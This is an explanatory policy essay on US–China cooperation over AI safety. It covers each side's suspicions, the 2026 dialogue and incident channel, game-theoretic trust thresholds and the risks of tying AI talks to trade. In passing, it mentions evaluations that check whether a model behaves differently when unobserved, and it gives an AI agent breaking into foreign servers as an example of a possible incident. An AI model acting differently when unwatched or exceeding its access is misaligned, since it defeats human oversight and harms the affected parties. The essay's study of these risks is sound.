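# Designing US–China AI safety cooperation that survives strategic distrust

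## What does each government suspect, and what have they agreed so far?

Cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety consists of the talks, promises and shared procedures the two governments use to try to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Officials first met for this purpose in Geneva in May 2024, but the two presidents did not agree on a regular dialogue and a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents until September 2026. The two countries make the world's most powerful AI models, with China slightly behind. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists cyber incidents and the loss of human control among the risks that call for cooperation.

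In public, the two governments describe the danger in similar terms. President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump in November 2026 that China and the United States should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", in remarks published by the trade site ChinaTechNews as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

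Strategic distrust stands in the way of cooperation because each government believes that the other's long-term aims are hostile. Even a helpful offer then looks like an attempt to gain an advantage. A government that fears only cheating can ask for inspections, but one that distrusts the other's reasons for cooperating will also wonder why the other side agreed to inspections.

### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Lim and Kok's examples from September 2026 are Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some developers keep such a model on their own computers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. Many leading Chinese developers do this. Nobody can recall weights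 once they are published, which is a problem for any agreement that assumes a company can switch off a dangerous model.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, testers may check whether it can break into a protected network, or whether it still follows its instructions when no one seems to be watching.

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than it would cost to build them from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own large models to make small, cheap versions. The dispute between the two countries is about distilling a competitor's model, which the leading American developers forbid in their terms of use.

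Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I and unofficial talks between experts Track II. Experts in Track II talks can speak more freely because they have no authority to commit their governments. One Track II series on AI and international security held its thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, with more than thirty participants, including former Pentagon official Colin Kahl. They discussed a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then, the two governments had held only one official meeting dedicated to AI.

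### Washington's suspicions

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other federal agencies formally accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of running "malicious campaigns" to distil American frontier models. The agencies added that the firms had likely acted with "Chinese government awareness", Lim and Kok report. Beijing rejected the accusation as "groundless".

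The agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of what its companies were doing, not that it had ordered it. Even so, the accusation turned a commercial complaint into a complaint against a state, twelve days before the two countries' delegations met in New York with AI on the agenda. It also makes joint safety work harder to win support for in Washington, because an outsider has to question a model at length to evaluate it thoroughly, and distillation works by the same kind of questioning.

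Americans also worry that Beijing uses talks to gain time. A country that is slightly behind benefits from anything that slows the leader, so China could favour restraint while it slows American companies, then lose interest once its own have caught up. This suspicion is based more on a presumed motive than on a documented act, and it is nearly impossible to disprove because a government that sincerely wanted a slower pace would behave in much the same way.

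The evidence for this suspicion is mixed. Lim and Kok note that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, which fits the suspicion. But Washington proposed the alert system for AI incidents, which does not slow either country's AI development. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that when officials were planning the talks in July 2026, China wanted technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. An American sceptic can read even that preference as a wish to learn from American engineers.

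American officials' worry about losing their lead shows in the limits they have put on the talks. Trump agreed to the alert system in September, but he was wary of further guardrails that might weaken America's lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". Some Americans who want to slow down share the worry about China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a safety slowdown in an essay published on 12 September, but wrote that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead.

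Chinese officials often ask for AI that is "secure and controllable". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, including state security. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion of state power. An American negotiator who hears Xi ask for AI under human control may therefore want to know whether he means control by the state.

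This suspicion has a real basis in Chinese law, but it applies less widely than it first appears to. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen is the same in both countries, whatever their rules on political speech. The overlap of meanings is a good reason to write narrow definitions into an agreement, but not to refuse to discuss pathogens.

### Beijing's suspicions

China complains that Washington talks about safety while really trying to hold China back. As evidence, it usually cites export controls. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, under rules that have changed over time.

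Bessent's speech of 10 November 2026 prompted further commentary in China. Two days later, China Daily published *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial whose title means roughly "US–China dialogue and cooperation on AI help to control risks". It accused the United States of contradicting itself by advocating cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China, and asked Washington to stop politicising technology and to refrain from confrontation between blocs. But it supported the dialogue, and recommended putting cooperation first and keeping competition within limits.

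Both governments already voiced such suspicions at the Geneva meeting of 2024, where the Chinese delegation protested against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI and the American delegation raised China's misuse of the technology. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a report on the meeting in the state-run newspaper Global Times, cited experts who said that China was open to cooperation and that "US hegemony" undermined it. China's complaint has outlasted a change of American president. Xi spoke more gently at the White House in September 2026, saying that the two countries compete in AI but have "even more reasons to cooperate", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

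The chip controls support the Chinese reading only in part. American officials have mostly defended them on grounds of national security, and seldom as a way to prevent AI accidents, so the controls do not show that American concern about accidents is a pretext. They do show that Washington wants to keep its lead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Trump saying that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. A safety rule that bound Chinese companies more tightly than American ones would also help preserve the American lead, whatever its purpose. In his essay, Amodei both calls for a slowdown and warns against a Chinese lead, which will not have reassured anyone in Beijing either.

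Some Chinese specialists think cooperation does not have to wait. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could create an alert system without first establishing strategic trust. They would only have to acknowledge certain shared vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, but he still expected some room for cooperation on issues of common interest.

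### Official contact since 2024

- 14 May 2024, Geneva. Yang Tao of the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House chaired the first intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no decisions, China-US Focus (2024) reported.
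- 16 November 2024, Lima. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- 20 September 2026, New York. Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during a round of trade consultations. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.
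- 23–25 September 2026, Washington. During Xi's state visit the two governments set up the AI dialogue and agreed to open an incident channel. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met for an hour during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), their third meeting of the year. Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks.

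The people in charge changed in the two years between the Geneva talks and the agreement in Beijing. Diplomats and national security staff ran the Geneva talks. In 2026 a treasury secretary and a vice premier took over, and the talks became part of the trade negotiations. This explains why China's Commerce Ministry described the New York session as the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultation mechanism, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although the Foreign Ministry had already held a first dialogue in Geneva. It also explains why both governments, when they announced the AI dialogue a few days later, gave a date for its "next" exchange.

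That exchange was due in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later the exchange was still pending, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

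It is unclear whether the AI dialogue session then took place. Xinhua's account of the summit mentions Xi's appeal on AI and an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it does not mention a session or name any participants. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI at the APEC gathering. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

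### Two texts and two names

The September agreement on AI has an American and a Chinese version, each three sentences long. The White House released the American version late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version on 26 September in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh on Xinhua's list of eight, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

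| | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | to exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

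The two governments' versions, both published within a day of the summit, match almost word for word except in what they call the technology. This suggests that officials negotiated a common text and then each put in their own government's terms. Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list of outcomes contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's report of what Xi said in Shenzhen two months later.

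Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean what everyone else calls AI, so the two names nominally refer to the same thing. The difference could still mislead an outsider, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. A dialogue confined to such systems would leave out most of what worries the two governments today.

More seriously, neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which events would be grave enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, an AI agent breaking into a foreign company's servers might or might not count. The two governments have yet to settle this question, and they cannot agree on a name for the technology.

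The wording is also modest, since to "exchange views" is about the least that two governments can promise each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs and reports that analysts saw its value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

### How such cooperation fails

Arrangements like this tend to fail in three ways. One is suspension, when a government stops attending, often because of a quarrel about something else. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control and non-proliferation talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, although nothing had gone wrong in the talks themselves. The AI dialogue could be suspended in the same way, since it takes place alongside trade negotiations and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

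An arrangement can also fail while still in force, if no one calls during a crisis or no one with authority answers. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up an alert system, but that the question is whether they will use it effectively. This failure is hard to foresee, since a channel may also go unused because no one has needed it.

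The remaining danger is that one side breaks a promise and the other cannot prove it or penalize it. The 2024 nuclear statement has this weakness, since neither government can inspect the other's command system to see what role software plays in it. The September agreement largely avoids the problem because a government can hardly violate a commitment to exchange views. But such a modest commitment also has limited effect. Harjani says "little will change" in the competition between the two countries' companies. A promise to limit what those companies build would change much more, but each government would need a way to check that the other had kept it.

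## How much trust does a proposal need?

A government that promises to stop training large AI models takes a bigger risk than one that promises to answer a telephone. Advocates of cooperation often say loosely that a lower-risk proposal "requires little trust". Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate how much trust a proposal requires.

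### The trust threshold

Suppose that two governments each have to choose between cooperating and defecting, and that neither knows what the other will choose. Defecting can mean breaking an agreement or simply staying out of it. Four payoffs describe how things can turn out for one of the governments:

- R if both cooperate
- T if it defects while the other cooperates
- S if it cooperates alone
- P if neither cooperates

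Call t the probability that the other government cooperates. Cooperating is then worth tR + (1 − t)S on average, and defecting is worth tT + (1 − t)P. Cooperating pays if

tR + (1 − t)S > tT + (1 − t)P,

which is the same as

t(R − T) > (1 − t)(P − S).

Here P − S is what a government loses if it cooperates and the other does not. R − T is how much better it does by keeping its word to a faithful partner than by cheating. If both are positive, solving for t gives

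t > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The fraction on the right is the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the other side will keep its word at which cooperating is worthwhile. It depends only on the ratio of P − S to R − T. If P − S is ten times as large as R − T, a government needs the other side to be more than ten times as likely to comply as not.

When S is at least as high as P, a government loses nothing by cooperating alone. If R also exceeds T, cooperating is better than not cooperating at any positive t.

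When T exceeds R and S is below P, no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice in a single round, because a government does better by cheating whether the other cooperates or cheats. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts it with the stag hunt, in which all the hunters would rather share a stag, but each may chase a rabbit for fear that the others will. Trust can bring about cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs or repeat the game.

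A low t differs from strategic distrust because the probability depends on the particular promise as well as on the country making it. Washington may believe that Beijing's long-term aims are hostile and still expect it to keep a promise because doing so suits Beijing.

### Four proposals

The numbers in this table are made up to illustrate the rule. Nobody has measured what these outcomes are worth to either government. P is zero in every row, so the other payoffs are gains or losses compared with no cooperation.

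| Proposal | R | T | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a test protocol | 3 | 1 | 1 | none: pays at any t |
| Open an incident channel | 4 | 3 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| Pause training, with no checks | 10 | 8 | −20 | about 0.91 |
| Pause training, with early detection of cheating | 10 | 2 | −4 | about 0.33 |

A test protocol is a written procedure for an evaluation. A government that publishes one gets some benefit even if the other government publishes nothing, because its own companies can use it. If both publish, they can also compare results. A government's payoff is 3 for publishing and 1 for not publishing if the other publishes, and 1 and 0 if the other does not.

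Cheating on an incident channel means listening to the other side's warnings and sending none. The honest government suffers a little embarrassment, scored here as −0.25, so the threshold is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. It should therefore open the channel even if it thinks there is only a 25% chance that the other will use it honestly.

The pause brings the largest joint benefit and needs the most trust. A government that pauses alone may lose its lead for good, and if the other complies, cheating gains it nearly as much as complying. Pausing therefore has the higher expected payoff only if a government puts the chance that the other will comply above 20 / (20 + 2), or about 91%. If it puts that chance at 50%, it would expect −5 from pausing and 4 from cheating.

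Early detection lowers the threshold without making the pause itself more valuable. The honest government finds out in time to resume training, so it loses 4 instead of 20, and the cheating government gains 2 instead of 8. The threshold falls to 4 / (4 + 8), or about 0.33. Cutting only the honest government's loss would leave it at 0.67, and cutting only the cheating government's gain would leave it at 0.71. This calculation doesn't show whether inspectors could catch cheating that early.

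### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up with a low t even if both would honour an agreement. Jervis attributes this to the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but any navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the idea to the United States and China. Some writers think that the first country to build an AI far more capable than people could dominate the rest, and the mere possibility could start an arms race.

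According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, so the most useful step is to reduce what a state would lose if the other side cheated. A state that could withstand that loss can wait to see what the other side does instead of cheating first. People often disagree about how large the loss would be. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought that the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while its supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Dario Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead in AI likewise implies that the loss would be very large.

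Negotiators can also reduce the gain from cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish verification, which lets each government check whether the other is complying, from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. They find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons, so it may have fewer sanctions left to threaten.

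A third lever is to choose steps that benefit a government whatever the other does, such as publishing a test protocol (see the table). Rendall and colleagues argue that safety research has this property because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. Their argument is weaker for research that also makes models more capable, because a rival could use that research to its own advantage.

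Each government has its own payoffs, so it also has an interest in lowering the other's threshold. Jervis notes that in the late 1950s some American defence analysts argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. The Soviet Union would then have less to fear from American cheating and could cooperate more easily. An American official who offered to help secure Chinese data centres for the same reason would struggle to defend the offer in Congress.

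### Small steps

Making a proposal smaller does not by itself reduce the trust it needs. If the unchecked pause is divided into ten equal steps, each step has a tenth of the payoffs (R is 1, T is 0.8 and S is −2), but the threshold is still 0.91.

Small steps help when each depends on the last. Suppose the two governments go on to the next step only if both have kept their word. Cooperating in the first step is then worth 1 and makes possible nine more steps worth up to 9 in total. R rises to 10, T and S stay the same, and the threshold for the first step drops to about 0.18 for a government that expects everything to go well afterwards. A government that expects to collect only half of the later benefit needs a t of about 0.3. Jervis makes the same case when he recommends breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated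 and loses little if it has not.

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a version of this for the nuclear arms race in 1962. In his scheme of graduated reciprocal steps, one government announces a small concession, carries it out without waiting for a promise in return and invites the other to respond in kind. If the other does, the next concession can be larger. The first government keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so its survival never depends on the other's goodwill. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained too. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against such tests that August. They had been negotiating a test ban for years, so it is hard to say how much Kennedy's announcement contributed.

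Misreadings can interrupt such a sequence. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish public misperceptions, which eventually lead to cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict traps. That is a reason to announce a step before taking it, as Osgood advised. Reversibility also matters, because a government can end a pause within a day but cannot recall published model weights.

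A first step can also be too small, because a hostile government will gladly keep a trivial promise if doing so persuades the other to trust it with something important. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) theorizes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. A good first step is therefore big enough that an untrustworthy government would be unwilling to give up the chance to cheat, and small enough that an honest one will risk taking it. In a 2005 book, Kydd concluded that honest states can always find such a step, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

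Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Their 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played a two-round game for money. A computer secretly made each player benign or hostile. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated, $0.67 for defecting against a partner who cooperated, $0.33 if both defected, and nothing for cooperating alone. These payoffs put the trust threshold at one half. Hostile players earned more by defecting against a cooperative partner than by mutual cooperation. The first round had the same structure, with stakes ranging from one-fifth to twice those of the second.

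When the first-round stakes were smallest, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little about which players were benign. At the largest stakes their share was nearly 85%, but few players cooperated. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were medium, as Kydd's theory predicts. The theory's predictions were much less accurate when trust started low. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even with medium stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for the Chinese Politburo or the US National Security Council, but the result suggests that real people want more trust than the formula requires.

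The steps in AI diplomacy that need the least trust also build the least. Publishing a test protocol benefits a hostile government as well as a friendly one, so it reveals little about a government's intentions. Some domestic decisions reveal more. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile. Gorbachev did not need an American concession to make this worthwhile, but a Soviet leader set on confrontation would probably not have done it. George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, later wrote that it impressed some of Gorbachev's severest sceptics. If Washington or Beijing passed a demanding domestic AI safety law, it might likewise impress sceptics on the other side, provided that a government bent on racing would refuse to pass such a law.

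### Relative gains

So far we have assumed that each government cares only about its own payoff. Trump's emphasis on beating China suggests that he would also count China's gains as American losses. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains.

Even a modest concern about the rival's gains can change these results. Suppose each government subtracts a fifth of its rival's payoff from its own. For the incident channel, R falls from 4 to 3.2, T rises slightly to 3.05 and S falls to −0.85. The threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.85, because honest use was only slightly better than cheating to begin with. The unchecked pause becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so no amount of trust makes cooperating the better choice. The threshold for the pause with early detection rises only from 0.33 to about 0.46, and publishing a test protocol is still worthwhile at any t.

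This probably exaggerates the danger to a real incident channel. Jervis observes that helping the other side makes cooperation more likely, as long as the help does not increase its ability to threaten you later. A government has little reason to withhold a warning about a runaway AI agent, because the warning adds little to anyone's power, whereas access to chips or model weights could add much more.

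Offensive realists, who expect great powers to compete whatever their intentions, go further. As Yoder and Haynes explain, they hold that a state can never be confident of another's motives and must assume the worst. That puts t close to zero, so only steps like the test protocol would survive. Yoder and Haynes object that a rational government cannot ignore evidence about its rival, although their own subjects ignored much of it.

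### Who decides what the payoffs are?

In 1903 a British army memorandum ranked three possible outcomes for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, in which only Britain built them, only Russia did, or both did. The author favoured building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

Arguments about an AI race turn on similar choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the view they oppose, on which a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. They give it payoffs of R 3, T 4, P 2 and S 0, a prisoner's dilemma. They then make three revisions:

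- Racing raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone, so P drops to 1.
- A lead may not bring lasting dominance, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, so T drops to 3.
- Cooperation reduces the risks and may ease military tension, so R rises to 5.

The revised game is a stag hunt with a threshold of one third. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, not the exact numbers, but even the order depends on accepting all three arguments. With only the first two revisions, R and T are equal and the threshold is 1, so a government could never do better by cooperating.

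Many people in Washington would put T much higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down later and use part of the lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead that way.

The payoffs could also be worse than any of these figures imply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the possibility that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race were that dangerous, P would fall below S. If T still exceeded R, the game would become Chicken, in which a government should hold back precisely when it expects the other to race. Jervis warns that in Chicken the side that seems more willing to let everything collapse can extract concessions. An American president who became convinced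 that racing was suicidal would be more willing to stop, but Beijing could also pressure that president more easily.

### Could safer AI make a race more likely?

Safety research may make an agreement harder to reach. Fear of an accident helps keep governments from racing, and research that reduces this fear makes racing more attractive.

Suppose better safety methods add 1 to the value of racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, whether or not the other side races. T becomes 4, P becomes 2 and the threshold doubles from one third to two thirds. If the methods also add 1 to the value of mutual cooperation, the threshold still rises to one half. In either case, two governments that each put t at 0.4 would have held back before the improvement and would race after it. If the improvement cut the risk of catastrophe in a race from 20% to 10%, they would have gone from not racing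 to a race with a 10% risk of catastrophe.

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by skipping precautions. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also grows when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut corners.

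The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which exaggerates the pressure if a second-place company can still do well. Its findings still bear on the plan for the United States and China to compare how they test advanced AI systems. Showing a rival how to run a test is safer than showing it the scores. The findings also suggest that safety research may encourage both sides to speed up if it only softens the consequences of carelessness, as in the example above. A precaution that takes almost no time is less likely to do so, because a company gains almost nothing by skipping it.

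## Can AI safety be kept apart from the rest of the relationship?

China has several times broken off talks with the United States because of an unrelated dispute, usually over Taiwan. Delinking is meant to prevent this by keeping cooperation on one subject separate from disputes over others, such as Taiwan or chips. Linkage instead makes progress on one subject depend on concessions in another. Both governments have to agree to delink a subject, but either can link it again on its own.

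### Why a government might prefer linkage

A government gains the most leverage by threatening to cancel talks on the subject the other side values most. A government that keeps saying how urgently it wants to cooperate on AI safety therefore also shows its rival that withholding this cooperation would be an effective way to apply pressure.

American presidents have used linkage too. In 1969 Richard Nixon's administration tried to make arms talks with the Soviet Union depend on Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. The talks began that November even though Nixon had received little help on Vietnam.

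Linkage can also enforce a promise. Take the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give to the pro-racing view: R 3, T 4, P 2 and S 0. Each government does better by cheating whatever the other does, so no amount of trust is enough. Suppose that each government also gets 2 from a trade deal, and that the deal ends if either one cheats on AI. Subtracting the lost trade benefit leaves R at 3 but lowers T to 2, P to 0 and S to −2. The trust threshold is then 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67, which is still high, but the two governments could now cooperate. The threat works only if they can detect cheating and if the injured government is willing to give up its own trade benefits to punish it.

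Linking AI to other issues also gives the AI promise more ways to fail. Suppose that trade, Taiwan, chips, drugs and AI each have an independent 10% chance a year of producing a quarrel bad enough to stop talks on that subject. AI talks kept separate from the other four have a 90% chance of lasting the year. If a quarrel over any of the five stops all talks, that chance drops to about 59%.

Linking AI safety to other issues makes most sense for promises that are tempting to break, such as a limit on training. Neither government gains much by cheating on an exchange of views or an incident channel, so there is little to enforce, and linkage mostly makes it easier for a dispute over another issue to end the talks.

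### Climate

John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, made the most open attempt to separate one issue from the rest of the relationship. In January 2021 he called climate a "critical standalone issue" and said that Washington would not trade away its complaints about intellectual property or the South China Sea for progress on it. China's Foreign Ministry replied that cooperation in one field depended on the relationship as a whole. That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Kerry by video link that Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert as well.

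Climate cooperation lasted another eleven months. In November 2021 the two countries issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference and promised a working group that would meet regularly. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Within days China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including drug enforcement and climate. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that earlier incidents, such as the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese jet, had also led to major pullbacks.

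Kerry protested that the suspension punished the whole world, and poor countries most of all. His complaint was fair, but China probably suspended the talks partly because Washington clearly cared about the climate.

Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022 to resume climate talks, just over three months after the suspension. Kerry did not travel to Beijing until the following July, and the working group promised in Glasgow started work only after a further joint statement in November 2023. Xi agreed to restart the military talks that same month, a year after agreeing to resume the climate talks. In both cases the two presidents had to meet first, which suggests that officials who lose a channel to a political crisis cannot easily restore it themselves.

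### Arms control

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first arms-control talks in several years. The Americans proposed steps to reduce the risk of a nuclear misunderstanding and later complained that Beijing never gave them a substantive answer. On 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry said it would postpone another round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Biden left office six months later without a second round. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November 2026, they called for fewer nuclear weapons, but an appeal by presidents is not the same as regular talks between specialists.

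Taiwan may have triggered the suspension of the talks without being the main reason for it. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity and does not want to negotiate limits while it is behind. If so, Beijing gave up little by suspending the talks, and keeping them separate from Taiwan would not have saved them for long. Kimmel thinks China's nuclear behavior is a better guide to the AI race than the arms-control treaties that advocates of an AI deal cite.

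Biden and Xi still reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima four months after the suspension. That agreement was much narrower than the suspended talks, and it didn't require further meetings that either side could later cancel.

### Science

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, and their successors renewed it about every five years. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, members of Congress argued that joint research helped China acquire technology with military uses. The Biden administration agreed to two six-month extensions, then let the agreement lapse in August 2024 but kept negotiating.

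On 13 December 2024 the two governments renewed the science agreement for five years, backdated to August. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies, excludes critical and emerging technologies, and adds rules on sharing data and on researchers' safety. This is an awkward precedent for AI safety, because the negotiators saved the agreement partly by keeping subjects such as AI out of it. It also shows that separating cooperation from other disputes requires persuading domestic critics as well as the other government. The science agreement would not have been helped if Beijing had promised to keep disputes over Taiwan from affecting it.

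### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

The AI dialogue is closely tied to the rest of the relationship, since Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent run it as part of the trade talks. *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry listed the dialogue among ten results of the September trade round, along with tariff cuts, coal and farm goods. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes the New York meeting and covers AI only in its last sentence.

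China's Foreign Ministry listed the AI dialogue separately from trade in the results it published after the presidents' summit. If the trade talks collapsed, officials who wanted to continue the AI dialogue could point out that the presidents had endorsed it in its own right, though opponents could say that it belonged to a mechanism that no longer met.

Placing AI with the trade teams brings it senior attention. Bessent and He Lifeng have led the trade talks since May 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*, and both can take a problem straight to their president. Bessent focused on the incident channel at the New York meeting, as Berkowitz notes, and the two governments announced it within a week. The trade teams also meet often, holding five rounds between May and October 2025, whereas the diplomats who met on AI in Geneva in 2024 never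 held a second session.

But a busy trade agenda can also crowd AI out. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy. The new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Neither government seems to have announced an AI session by the end of the month, although both had promised one.

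A more serious risk is that negotiators will trade safety commitments for concessions on tariffs or chips. They already trade technology rules in these talks. In Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend a rule that extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists, and China agreed to suspend countermeasures. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) covers both this exchange and the first AI session, because He and Bessent's teams handled both. Beijing could plausibly offer to stop its companies from publishing dangerous model weights if Washington sold it better chips, or Washington could make its incident warnings depend on soybean purchases.

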